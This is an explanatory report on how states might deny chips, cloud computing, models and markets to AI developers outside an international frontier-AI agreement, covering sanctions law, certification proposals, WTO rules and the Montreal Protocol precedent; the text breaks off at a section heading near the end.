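# Denying market access and imposing secondary sanctions on AI developers outside an international agreement

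## What it would mean to shut an AI developer out

Governments have long used trade to put pressure on people outside their borders. They refuse to sell certain goods, close their markets and banks to certain firms, and sometimes punish foreigners who go on dealing with the target. Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence would use these tools against AI developers. Under these proposals, a group of member states would agree to limit the training of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, or to follow common safety rules for it. An offshore developer is a company or laboratory that builds advanced AI in a non-member state and does not follow the rules. To shut it out, members would deny it access to their chips, computing, models and customers, and might penalise third parties that supplied it instead.

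No agreement with such measures exists. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). It covers testing methods and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). These reports describe no limits on training and no measures for dealing with outsiders. The evidence on shutting a developer out therefore comes from proposals and from cases in which states withheld something similar from others.

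### Why one outsider matters

An agreement to restrain AI development burdens its members but not developers outside it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would halt work towards AI far smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The drawbacks it lists include useful AI that nobody will build, losses to industry and financial markets, and the end of the American lead. An offshore developer can keep training after members have stopped, and it can offer customers products that members' firms may no longer make. Scher and colleagues judge that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They think that without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest actor would undermine a US-China agreement, probably within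 a couple of years.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the chase between a leader and a follower. The follower's progress each month is the sum of two terms:

progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

A follower's own research speeds up as it gets more computing power, and also as its models improve, because AI helps with AI research. The follower also progresses through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the frontier to those behind it. Gan sets the diffusion rate, δ, at about 0.106, so diffusion alone closes roughly a tenth of the gap each month. A follower six months behind then gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. It needs more than six months because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap narrows.

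These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because Gan chose the model's parameters to reproduce a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the follower starts six months behind and takes 12 months to catch up. The 81% follows from that choice. The model does show the direction of the effect, which is that the follower takes longer to catch up if either its own research or the spread of knowledge is reduced. Denying it chips and rented computing would reduce its research, while denying it access to members' models would close off one way for knowledge to spread. Computing power matters a good deal. In the model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months.

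An outsider could also break up an agreement without overtaking anyone. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, gives a representative case of what would make a member withdraw. A non-member that was well behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and starts to build the facilities for them. In such a case, members who expect the non-member to draw level have a reason to leave before it has trained anything. Finke recommends requiring members to give four months' notice of withdrawal, since the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months.

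### What members could withhold

Of the four things that members could deny, only chips are physical goods that customs officers can intercept. The American company Nvidia designs many of the most advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Export licensing officials, such as those at the US Commerce Department, decide where the chips may go. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend that inspectors track chips instead of searching for secret data centres. They argue that the chip supply chain is narrow, whereas a developer can spread one training run over many sites. But an ordinary chip keeps working after delivery even if the seller later cuts off the buyer, so a ban on sales mainly hinders a developer's next cluster and has little effect on one already running.

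Rented computing is a service in which the developer sends its code and data to another company's data centre and pays for the time. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and many smaller cloud companies would apply the denial, and could do so in an afternoon by closing the developer's account. It is harder for them to know which accounts belong to the developer, because it can rent through a subsidiary or a reseller. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and their ultimate owners, as the law firm Steptoe describes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Landscape of US National Security Law* (2024).

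Members' models are harder to classify, because a model is a file. The file holds a very large set of numbers produced by training, called parameters or weights, and anyone who has it and enough computers can run the model. Most leading American developers keep the files of their best models private and sell access over the internet as a hosted service. The user sends a question, the company's computers (or a cloud company's) run the model, and the user gets an answer back. OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can refuse an offshore developer an account, much as a cloud company can. The developer would then lose a tool it could have used to write code, plan experiments or produce training data.

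Other developers publish the file, a practice known as open weights. Anyone can then download the model, run it and modify it, and no official can recall the copies. Export law gives members little help. According to Steptoe, US export controls do not cover unclassified software that its maker publishes without restriction, with limited exceptions. To keep an open-weight model from outsiders, members would have to prevent its publication. They would also have to guard unpublished files. Scher and Thiergart include security against weight theft among the measures on which work must begin early.

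The last thing members can deny a developer is customers, and with them revenue. Apple and Google, which run the main app stores, would apply this denial, along with banks and card networks, government purchasing offices, and regulators who can order internet providers to block a site. Their reach depends again on the form of the product. An order to block a hosted service can work for most users, but some can get around it with a VPN, which routes their traffic through another country so that they appear to be there. A teenager who does this risks little, but a hospital or an insurer has auditors, contracts and a legal department, and would probably obey the ban. With open weights, there is no traffic to block once the file is on the user's own machine. A member can still forbid its companies to use the model, though a developer that gives its weights away may have earned nothing from those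 users.

### Sanctions and export controls

The law offers members three main ways of imposing these denials, which differ in whom or what they bind.

Primary sanctions bind the sanctioning state's own people and firms. After Russia annexed Crimea, for example, the US government prohibited new investment there by Americans (Moehr 2018, *Secondary Sanctions*), but a Turkish investor did not have to comply. Steptoe points out that a firm can owe a civil penalty for breaking US primary sanctions even if it had no reason to know that it was doing so. In the AI case, a member would forbid its own cloud companies to rent to the offshore developer.

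Secondary sanctions penalise foreigners, such as a Turkish investor, for dealings with the target that may be legal where they live. In 1996, the US Congress mandated sanctions on foreign firms that took part in developing Iran's oil. According to *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, US officials can choose penalties ranging from refusing export licences or American bank loans to adding the foreigner to the blacklist. Fines and prosecutions play little part. The threat works on firms that need the American financial system more than they need the target's business, and other firms can ignore it. Besides deterring third parties, secondary sanctions are meant to cut the target off from resources that would soften the original sanctions or help it evade them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Sanctions* (2025).

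Export controls apply to particular items. Nvidia's H200 chip needs a US licence to go to China, and in November 2026 it was the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could get with one, according to the Treasury Secretary's remarks in AsiaOne. As Steptoe explains, American jurisdiction stays with a controlled item when it crosses a border, so a resale from one foreign country to another can need a licence too. The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to certain goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. Secondary sanctions also reach foreigners, but on a different legal basis. A foreign factory that ships a controlled chip without a licence has violated US export law, while a foreign bank can lose its access to the American market under secondary sanctions even if it has broken no law.

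### Three aims, and how much each demands

Members might want to persuade the developer's home country to join, to slow the developer down, or merely to keep its products out of their own markets. A measure that achieves one of these aims may not achieve the others.

Persuading a government to join requires making membership the better deal for it. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China would attract nearly all other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing economic sanctions on the reluctant. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes a similar argument about an agreement among chip producers. Once it was in place, states would have an incentive to take part, whatever they first thought of it, in order to keep their access to advanced chips. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*,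 on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more optimistic, arguing that a government that understood superintelligence as a threat to its own survival would want to sign. That may be right, but the same page allows that some leaders would not be convinced, and for them it holds military force in reserve, which goes well beyond trade policy.

A denial meant to persuade a country to sign the agreement can work even if some goods get through. If smugglers bring in a fifth of the chips the country wants, losing the rest still puts pressure on its government. But the denial has to be reversible, and the government has to believe that signing will bring relief, or it will have little reason to sign.

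Slowing a developer is a more demanding aim. It needs nobody's consent, but it has to hold for as long as the agreement does, and every chip that gets through speeds the developer up. Partial success may also slow the developer less than one would expect. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the computing power it uses, so that four times the chips give twice the pace. On that assumption, members who took away three quarters of a lab's research chips would only halve the pace of its own research. The target also adapts over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* concedes that chip controls encourage smuggling, research into methods that need less computing, and domestic chip industries.

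Keeping a developer's products out of members' markets is the least demanding aim, since each member acts on its own territory and some leakage does no great harm. It makes sense if members fear that an unsafe product will injure their citizens, or that their own firms will lose sales to a rival that doesn't pay for safety. Keeping the products out slows the developer only to the extent that the developer relied on sales in those markets.

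The aims can also work against each other. A complete and permanent ban on chips is likely to slow a lab for some years, but also to convince the lab's government that it needs its own chip industry. Once it has one, the offer of foreign chips will not persuade it to join the agreement.

### An invented lab

To make the real cases easier to compare, suppose a 300-person lab in a non-member state rents 50,000 AI chips and earns two thirds of its revenue in member states. It publishes the weights of its older models but offers the newest only as a hosted service.

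The draft by Scher and colleagues would forbid any training run above 10^24 computing operations. If the rented chips match Nvidia's H100, a chip from the early 2020s, and run at 40% of their peak speed, the lab would pass that limit in about 14 hours. A quarter of the chips would take a little over two days. Sixteen chips, the most the draft would allow outside monitored facilities, would take about five years. To keep the lab below such a limit, members would have to remove almost all of its computing.

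A ban on selling chips to the lab would have no effect at first, because the lab rents its chips from a cloud company. If that company is from a member state, a primary sanction ends the rental. If it is from the lab's own country or a third country, members have to threaten it with secondary sanctions, or refuse to sell it more chips unless it drops the lab as a customer. Whether the threat works depends on how much of the company's other business is in member states. The lab could also get chips elsewhere. Fifty thousand H100s would have cost about $1.6 billion in 2025, at the price Scher and colleagues give, which most firms of 300 people could not afford but many governments could.

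Losing its customers in member states would leave the lab with a third of its revenue. It could keep paying for its chips from sales only if the rent and its other costs came to less than that. Otherwise someone else would have to cover the shortfall, most likely investors outside the member states or the lab's own government, which may come to see the lab as a national asset once foreigners have tried to close it. Members could block most of their citizens from using the newest model, though people with VPNs could still reach it. The older models are already on other people's computers, in member states and elsewhere, and would stay there.

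## Proposals for treating countries outside an AI agreement

The hypothetical lab breaks no local law, because its government has not joined the agreement and has no equivalent rules. Most proposals for dealing with such labs therefore put pressure on the country. They make trade in chips or AI products depend on how the government regulates its developers, and leave the government to deal with the lab. They differ over who judges the government, what trade the country can lose, and whether it can lose that trade merely for staying out of the agreement.

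### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) works out such a scheme in detail. An International AI Organization would write minimum safety standards with national regulators, then decide whether each country met them. Under this approach, called jurisdictional certification, the organisation would approve a country's whole system of regulation instead of individual firms or models. It would examine both the country's laws and its government's ability to enforce them.

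As an example of a standard, they suggest that a certified country should require licences for training runs above about 10^24 operations, for firms that carry out large training runs, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips. Data-centre operators would have to turn away unlicensed firms. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training above the same threshold, whereas this proposal would allow it with a licence. The invented lab could carry on if its country joined and gave it a licence. A country too small or too poor to run its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its firms, which would make joining easier. But the scheme covers only civilian AI, so it would not apply to a lab that its government took over for military work.

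Members would enforce certification through their domestic laws, beginning with imports. They would allow the sale of AI products only if every country in the supply chain had a certificate. Trager and colleagues intend this to cover any AI involved in developing a product, which would have to have been trained in a certified country. Suppose a Brazilian carmaker designs a gearbox with help from a model that a lab trained in an uncertified country. Importing the gearbox would break the rule even if Brazil had a certificate, although the gearbox contains no AI and a customs officer couldn't tell by looking at it that the model had been used.

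An import rule of this kind would put pressure on third parties much as secondary sanctions do, since the carmaker risks its sales in member states by using the offshore developer's model. It would also be hard to apply. Trager and colleagues point to the timber trade, where auditors follow certified wood through every owner because nobody can tell it from other wood by inspection. They note that developers can mark digital files too, but concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. Open-weight models are harder to trace than timber because a designer can download one for free, without leaving an invoice for an auditor to find.

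As a next step, members would require a country to hold a certificate before they sold it AI chips, models or other inputs. A member could still refuse to sell to a certified country for reasons of its own. That weakens the offer somewhat, because a government that passes all the required laws might still not get its chips. Trager and colleagues also recommend a rule from existing export-control groups, whose members agree not to sell what another member has refused to sell. Otherwise an outsider could go from one seller to the next until it found a willing one.

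### Making enforcement a condition of membership

A country that enforces a ban loses trade, while every member benefits, so each government has a reason to leave enforcement to the others. Trager and colleagues propose making enforcement of the import and export bans a condition of certification. A country that went on buying AI from an uncertified neighbour would lose its own certificate, and the remaining members would then have to bar its products too. They argue that avoiding enforcement would then require collective action, because a government that wanted to stop enforcing would have to persuade the others to change the rules.

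As an invented example, suppose a member does 40% of its AI trade with one very large market, 35% with the other members and 25% with outsiders. If it drops the ban, it keeps the 25% but loses the other 75%, so it enforces the ban. Now suppose the large market leaves the agreement. The member would lose 65% of its trade by staying and enforcing the ban, but only 35% by leaving. It then has good reason to leave, and its departure makes the choice harder for the next country.

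Trager and colleagues fear that the exit of a few key markets might set off this cascade. They think the agreement, if it survived at all, would then shrink to a weaker version in which members only ask each other to enforce it. They also expect the stronger version to need more political will at the start. In its favour, they cite maritime rules that already work this way and research finding that treaties with a trade component more often achieve their aims.

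The condition also depends on members being willing to revoke a certificate. If a small member stops enforcing, the others can bar its AI products at little cost, but decertifying the United States or the European Union would cut them off from one of the largest markets in the world, and they might well overlook the breach. The condition would therefore constrain small members more than large ones, even though the departure of a large member is what could start a cascade.

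### Keeping chips from countries that stay out

Members could also restrict chip exports instead of imports. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not comply with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the agreement, members would not sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a country until a similar agency for AI had found it compliant.

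The plan has four phases, and denial comes last:

1. Chip companies give each advanced chip a unique identity and report its sales to a registry. At a minimum, six companies would report: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Auditors check the registry at random. If a chip is missing, the last recorded holder answers for it.
3. Manufacturers build security features into new chips. One possible feature is a processor that needs a fresh electronic certificate from time to time and slows or stops the chip without it.
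4. Members withhold chips from countries that do not take part in the agency's system.

This sequence makes sense because a ban achieves little if nobody knows where the chips go. The third phase would also let members slow or stop chips they had already sold, but only those made with the new features.

Belfield's main worry is a country that sets itself up as a "compute haven", like a tax haven, where developers could go to escape regulation. To deal with one, the agreement would need active help from only a few governments, because the companies at the supply chain's chokepoints are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The agreement would also affect few goods, since Belfield and co-authors estimated that the most advanced AI chips make up less than one in 400,000 of all chips.

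Scher and colleagues propose much broader restrictions. Their draft treaty has a "presumption of denial" for sales to non-members of AI chips and the machines that make them, meaning that sales are refused unless there is a special reason to allow them. Members would also need authorisation to sell outsiders any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better. That technology dates from the early 2010s, and many chips in ordinary electronics are made with it or something newer. A country with no AI industry that stayed out because it disliked the treaty's politics could therefore have to apply for permission to buy parts for televisions.

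Even among members, the draft treats chips and chip-making machines differently. It presumes approval for transfers of chips, but a transfer of the machines would need the consent of every member of an Executive Council, which at first would consist of the United States and China. The machines face the stricter rule because a factory can produce chips for many years, while a chip is useful for only a few. A country could join, build an industry with other members' help and then leave. The draft tries to prevent this by requiring 12 months' notice of withdrawal, during which the departing country would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. The country might not comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the NPT to continue its nuclear programme, and that the sanctions that followed did not stop it.

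The rule on non-members also creates a problem with Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but would have difficulty signing a treaty because of its diplomatic status. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections. It has a similar arrangement with the United States and the IAEA for nuclear material, although it is not a party to the NPT. "Non-member" would then have to mean a country that does not accept the rules, whether or not it has signed.

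The draft would let non-members go on renting chips in member states, because inspectors would already be monitoring those chips. Scher and colleagues mention that members could also ban this renting, and ban access to their models over the internet, if necessary. The invented lab could keep its 50,000 rented chips if they were in a member state, but it could not use them for a training run above the limit. If the chips were outside the agreement, the lab could train whatever it liked, though the company that owned the chips would have trouble replacing them.

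A government can impose such conditions without waiting for an international agency. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill introduced in March 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would stop the building of AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed laws against their harms. According to LegisLetter's guide to the bill, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, the Commerce Secretary would also have to prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centres or large-scale training to countries without comparable rules. The prohibition would cover networking and storage equipment as well as chips, and would extend to re-exports between foreign countries and transfers within a country.

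Foreign countries would need a broad set of laws to qualify for exports. *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* describes these as laws that would protect the climate, keep utility bills down, prevent job losses and share the wealth that AI companies generate. Few governments, if any, would have all of these laws when the bill took effect, so in practice it would initially ban exports to nearly every country, including allies. The United States would not have the laws either, since the moratorium lasts only until Congress passes them, and a foreign government could reasonably ask why it should go first.

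WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber, and it lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Another bill, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, is less specific about foreign countries. That bill would make it US policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world through international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls.

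### Penalties that go beyond chips

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, any country that stays out loses access to chips. Harsher measures require credible evidence that the country, or a company on its territory, is developing superintelligence or is about to. Members would first respond with trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The draft permits military force against AI facilities only as a last resort.

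Inspectors cannot tell from a half-trained model what it will become, so the draft uses a presumption to decide what counts as developing superintelligence. If development breaks the treaty's limits without authorisation from the treaty's technical body, members must assume that its aim is superintelligence. Even if the hypothetical lab were only training a model to translate novels, it would pass the training limit in about 14 hours, as calculated above, and its country would then be open to sanctions.

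MIRI, the research institute where Scher and colleagues work, recommends more measures against non-members in a companion essay. Members would ban imports of AI services developed in non-member countries and restrict raw materials and other inputs for their AI industries. Members would also make it illegal for their own citizens to fund, host, teach or equip banned research anywhere. This is a primary sanction as this report uses the term, and it may be one of the more useful ones, because few people know how to advance frontier AI and a non-member could gain a good deal by hiring a handful of them. MIRI would combine the threat of arrest with offers of paid positions in safer research.

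The same essay proposes rewards for joining. Member countries could use the coalition's computing clusters for permitted purposes, and poorer members would get technical help and partial funding for monitoring. These rewards would matter most to small countries, for which monitoring is expensive relative to their economies.

All these plans give the United States a leading role, alone or with China. Middle powers might instead start a coalition without waiting for either. In one design, the agreement takes effect once its signatories have at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of outsiders' AI services. They also publish red lines for AI research and the penalty for crossing each one, so that countries know the penalties in advance. The penalties start with tighter export controls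 and rise through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation. All members impose a penalty at the same time, so that the target cannot easily single out one country for retaliation.

Such a coalition would target the superpowers, among others. Each new member is meant to increase the losses from staying out, until one superpower sees an advantage in joining and isolating the other. But the proposal includes a warning that a superpower might accept enormous temporary losses to reach superintelligence first if it thinks that goal is within reach.

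Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* describes a similar plan as "an all-in strategy with no off-ramps" and with great rewards for any member that defects. The invented trade figures above suggest that the point about defection is right. A coalition with a fifth of the world's economy would ask its members to give up much or all of their trade with the other four fifths. Washington or Beijing could offer one member an exemption in return for leaving, and the threat of losing the coalition's market would not be enough to keep that member in. Much would depend on who joined first. Without the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, which control goods that both superpowers need, the coalition would have little to withhold except access to its customers.

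Leicht adds that laws which use a consumer market to change behaviour abroad work best the first time a government tries them. If so, members that had already lost the advantage of surprise by using such a law in a smaller dispute, such as one over privacy or competition, would get less from a ban on AI services.

### What aviation, shipping and banking can teach

Trager and colleagues borrow their scheme from three industries in which an international body judges countries and national governments act on its judgements.

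In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but it does not ground airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration separately assesses countries against the same standards. If a country falls short, the agency can ban that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China and the European Union have related rules. Governments can also act quickly on their own. In 2015, Britain stopped all flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh airport after a Russian charter flight from there crashed in the Sinai desert.

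The International Maritime Organization audits countries in a similar way and also leaves enforcement to them. Ports can detain or refuse entry to ships from a country that does not meet the organization's standards. A ship from a compliant country may also face inspections and delays if it has called at a non-compliant port, which gives shipowners in compliant countries a reason to avoid such ports. A supply-chain rule would put similar pressure on the Brazilian carmaker.

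The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up to fight money laundering, assesses a country's laws and whether its authorities carry them out. It places countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list. Trager and colleagues see this as the FATF's version of certification.

Trager and colleagues offer two figures as evidence that such systems work. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when the aviation body was founded, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. The share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Neither figure is strong evidence about the effect of shutting countries out. Aircraft and air traffic control improved enormously after 1944, and would have done so without any threat to ban foreign airlines. The FATF figure is better evidence because it concerns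 what governments did, and it suggests that many of them will change their laws when an international body monitors them. But a country can adopt the recommended laws and still launder money. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that trends in money laundering, and hence the FATF's effectiveness, are hard to assess.

AI also differs from these industries. Aircraft have to land and ships have to dock, which gives officials a chance to turn them away, but a model delivered over the internet does not go through customs.

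A more serious difference is that a country that bars an unsafe airline has largely solved its own problem, because the airline endangers the people on its aircraft and under them. The draft by Scher and colleagues responds to the fear that a lab will lose control of a very capable system, which would be just as dangerous to member states if the system had never been on sale there. An import ban could help only by putting pressure on the lab's finances or its government.

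Governments also have less to gain from lax aviation rules than they might from lax AI rules. Neglecting aircraft maintenance saves a country some money but leads to deaths among its own citizens. If a country hopes to lead in an extremely valuable technology by letting its labs ignore the agreement's limits, the threat of lost trade would have to outweigh that hope to deter it.

The comparison with aviation is more encouraging on helping countries comply. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan found a serious safety concern, the aviation body sent staff, and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained local officials until the concern was resolved. Some countries may stay outside an AI agreement only because they have nobody who can run a licensing system, and this sort of help would do more than a ban to bring them in.

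### Whether trade law allows it

Most countries belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules limit how far members may discriminate against one another. One WTO treaty, the GATT, covers goods such as chips. Another, the GATS, covers services, which probably include hosted AI models. Trager and colleagues admit that it is debatable whether these treaties apply to AI, since neither deals with it specifically. They assume that the treaties do apply, and what follows is based on the same assumption.

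The basic obligation under WTO rules is to treat like products from different members alike. A law that admits software from certified countries but bars similar software from uncertified ones appears to breach it. To defend the law, a government would have to show that it falls under one of the exceptions in the treaties.

Both treaties have an exception for measures necessary to protect life or health, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily or serve as a disguised restriction on trade. To decide whether a measure is necessary, WTO judges consider how important its purpose is, how much it contributes to that purpose, how severely it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think the dangers of AI easily meet the first requirement. They expect the bans to pass as a whole if the bans reduce the danger and follow agreed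 international standards.

The requirement about alternatives may cause more trouble than Trager and colleagues suggest. The hypothetical lab's government could say that members should test the lab's model, or inspect the lab, before they shut out a whole country. Members would presumably reply that the danger arises during training, before there is a product to test, and that only a government can supervise training on its own territory. That is a good reply, but it means members would be banning a product because of how it was made, not because of a fault in the product. According to Trager and colleagues, the exceptions "arguably" extend to methods of production. Members would also have to show that the ban contributes to safety, which depends on whether the foreign government gives way, and nobody can prove that in advance.

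The treaties also have a security exception, which gives governments more discretion. A state may take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The part of the GATT exception that Trager and colleagues cite covers war or another emergency in international relations. A government that sincerely regarded an offshore lab as a threat to its survival could plausibly argue that this part applies.

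This argument would be harder to make if the government had given other reasons. One of MIRI's grounds for banning imports is that non-members' firms might otherwise undercut firms in the coalition. That concern may be sensible, because companies that lose sales will lobby their governments to leave the coalition. But the ban on disguised restrictions is supposed to stop governments from protecting domestic firms against cheaper foreign ones. The Sanders data centre bill would have a similar problem, since a country's failure to share the wealth of AI companies does not obviously threaten American lives or security.

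An international standard would help the defence, because WTO rules on technical regulations rely heavily on such standards to distinguish honest safety rules from protectionism. Trager and colleagues suggest that the International AI Organization they propose could supply these standards. A standard that nearly all governments had helped to write would presumably carry more weight than one written by a dozen allies.

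### Objections to penalising outsiders

A treaty normally binds only the states that accept it, and some governments will object to being punished for breaking an agreement they never joined. Belfield expects critics to say that the Secure Chips Agreement, like the NPT, unfairly divides the world into states that are allowed to have a dangerous capability and states that are not. Countries that buy many chips but lack strong AI regulation, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, could resent it most.

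Supporters can reply that members are only deciding what they themselves will buy and sell. They can also argue that members have a legitimate interest in how a non-member regulates its labs, because the risks cross borders, and that the non-member can regain access by adopting the rules. This reply is fairly convincing for the certification system that Trager and colleagues propose, which would give countries without frontier AI seats on the governing board and let each government choose how to meet the standards.

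The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let only members own large AI clusters, which extends its control to chips that a non-member has already bought or made. A country that joined to escape the restrictions would gain little influence, because only the United States and China would sit on the council at first, and the council could amend the treaty without anyone else's consent. American or Chinese inspectors could block any training run above 10^22 operations in any member state. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement by arguing that these two countries lead in AI and that a small council can act fast. Both points are true, but the government of Brazil or Indonesia might still conclude that it was being asked to hand its AI policy to two foreign powers.

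Another common complaint is that restrictions at home will let less careful countries get ahead. MIRI answers that those countries cannot get far without chips. Besides Nvidia and TSMC, chip production depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. It also depends on two Korean companies and an American one, which dominate the market for the fast memory the chips need. MIRI argues that if the United States, China and their close allies all belonged to the coalition, outsiders would find it virtually impossible to produce state-of-the-art chips. The chips they already had would wear out or become obsolete.

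The answer is persuasive if China joins, but Belfield thinks the agency behind the Secure Chips Agreement would more likely consist of American allies without China. The main outsider would then be a country that is already trying to reproduce every step of the supply chain, and the complaint would have a good deal of force.

Better software could also make up for missing chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. If outsiders kept up that pace alone, a training run that needs 50,000 chips today would need about 200 in five years, and members would find it far harder to keep so few chips out of a country. Outsiders would probably progress more slowly, because most leading researchers live in countries that MIRI expects to join, and those researchers could not legally help. MIRI thinks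 a state short of computing power would need many years to overcome the coalition's advantage. Even so, a ban that is strict enough at first may be too loose by its fifth year. The draft partly allows for this by letting the head of its technical body tighten the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the council has to agree.

Some people doubt that an agreement needs strong enforcement, because if racing to build superintelligence is as dangerous as the proposals assume, governments should want to hold back for their own sake. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) provides a basis for this view by arguing that the race is a trust dilemma rather than the prisoner's dilemma many suppose it to be. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back if it is confident that the other will too,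 and it races only out of fear that the other is racing. If that is right, assuring governments that others are holding back matters more than threatening them.

A numerical example shows how much assurance they need. Suppose a government values the outcomes as follows: 4 if everyone holds back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if it races and others do too, and 0 if it holds back while others race. Let *p* be the probability that all the others hold back. Then:

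value of holding back = 4*p*

value of racing = 3*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*

Holding back is better for our government when *p*, the probability that every other country holds back, is more than one half. That seems achievable with a single rival. But if ten other countries could build superintelligence, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the probability that all ten do so is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Our government therefore races, even though it would prefer that nobody did.

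Denying chips to non-members can help here even if it doesn't pressure any country into complying, because it reduces the number of countries that have to be trusted. If only three of the ten could get enough chips, the probability that all three held back would be 0.9^3, or about 73%, and holding back would again be the better choice.

The argument from shared fear also assumes that governments share the fear. Some countries will stay out of an agreement because they think the danger is exaggerated, and the values in the example don't apply to them. A government that sees superintelligence mainly as a prize would most prefer to race alone. Assurances that everyone else has stopped will only encourage it, so members would have to rely on making the race expensive or denying it chips.

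## The ozone treaty's ban on trade with non-members

Governments have once before made it costly to stay out of a safety treaty, the Montreal Protocol, and every country eventually joined. They adopted it in 1987 to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. Halons, a related group, went into fire extinguishers.

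CFCs do the same damage wherever someone releases them. If production had moved to non-members, members would have lost the business and the ozone layer would have been no better protected. The negotiators included trade bans partly to prevent this and partly to get more countries to join. According to Brack, who studied the treaty's trade measures, the negotiators later disagreed about which aim had mattered more.

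### The bans, step by step

The trade rules are in Article 4 of the treaty. The 1987 text, which the UN Environment Programme publishes as UNEP's *Article 4*, deals with three groups of goods:

1. **The chemicals themselves.** Within a year of the treaty taking effect, members had to stop importing them from non-members. From 1993, members that were developing countries could not export them to non-members either.
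2. **Products containing the chemicals**, such as a refrigerator with CFCs in its cooling circuit. Members had three years to draw up a list of these. A year after the list took effect, they had to stop importing the listed products from non-members, unless they had objected to the list.
3. **Products made with the chemicals but not containing them**, such as a circuit board that a factory had cleaned with a CFC solvent. Members had five years to decide whether a ban or restriction was feasible.

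The treaty took effect on 1 January 1989, so the ban on importing the chemicals from non-members began a year later. Members later extended the ban on exports to non-members so that it applied to every member, rich or poor. An import ban has little effect on a non-member with no CFC factory, but an export ban could leave it without CFCs to refill its refrigerators.

Members also promised to discourage exports of technology for making or using the chemicals, and to give no new subsidies, credits or insurance for exports that would help non-members produce them. They exempted equipment for recycling the chemicals and for developing alternatives, so non-members could still buy what they needed to give up CFCs.

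A non-member could be exempted from the import bans if a meeting of the parties found that it fully complied with the treaty's controls and had supplied data to prove it. The bans therefore penalized countries for ignoring the controls rather than for not signing. Scher and colleagues' suggestion that Taiwan declare itself bound by an AI treaty follows the same principle.

The trade ban can also apply to members. In the current version of UNEP's *Article 4*, a country counts as a non-member for any chemical whose controls it has not accepted. A country that joined in 1988 could then count as a non-member for a chemical that members added in 1992. An AI agreement would need a similar rule if its limits had to tighten as software improved. Otherwise, a country could join early, refuse every later limit and keep its access to members' markets.

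### Goods made with CFCs but not containing them

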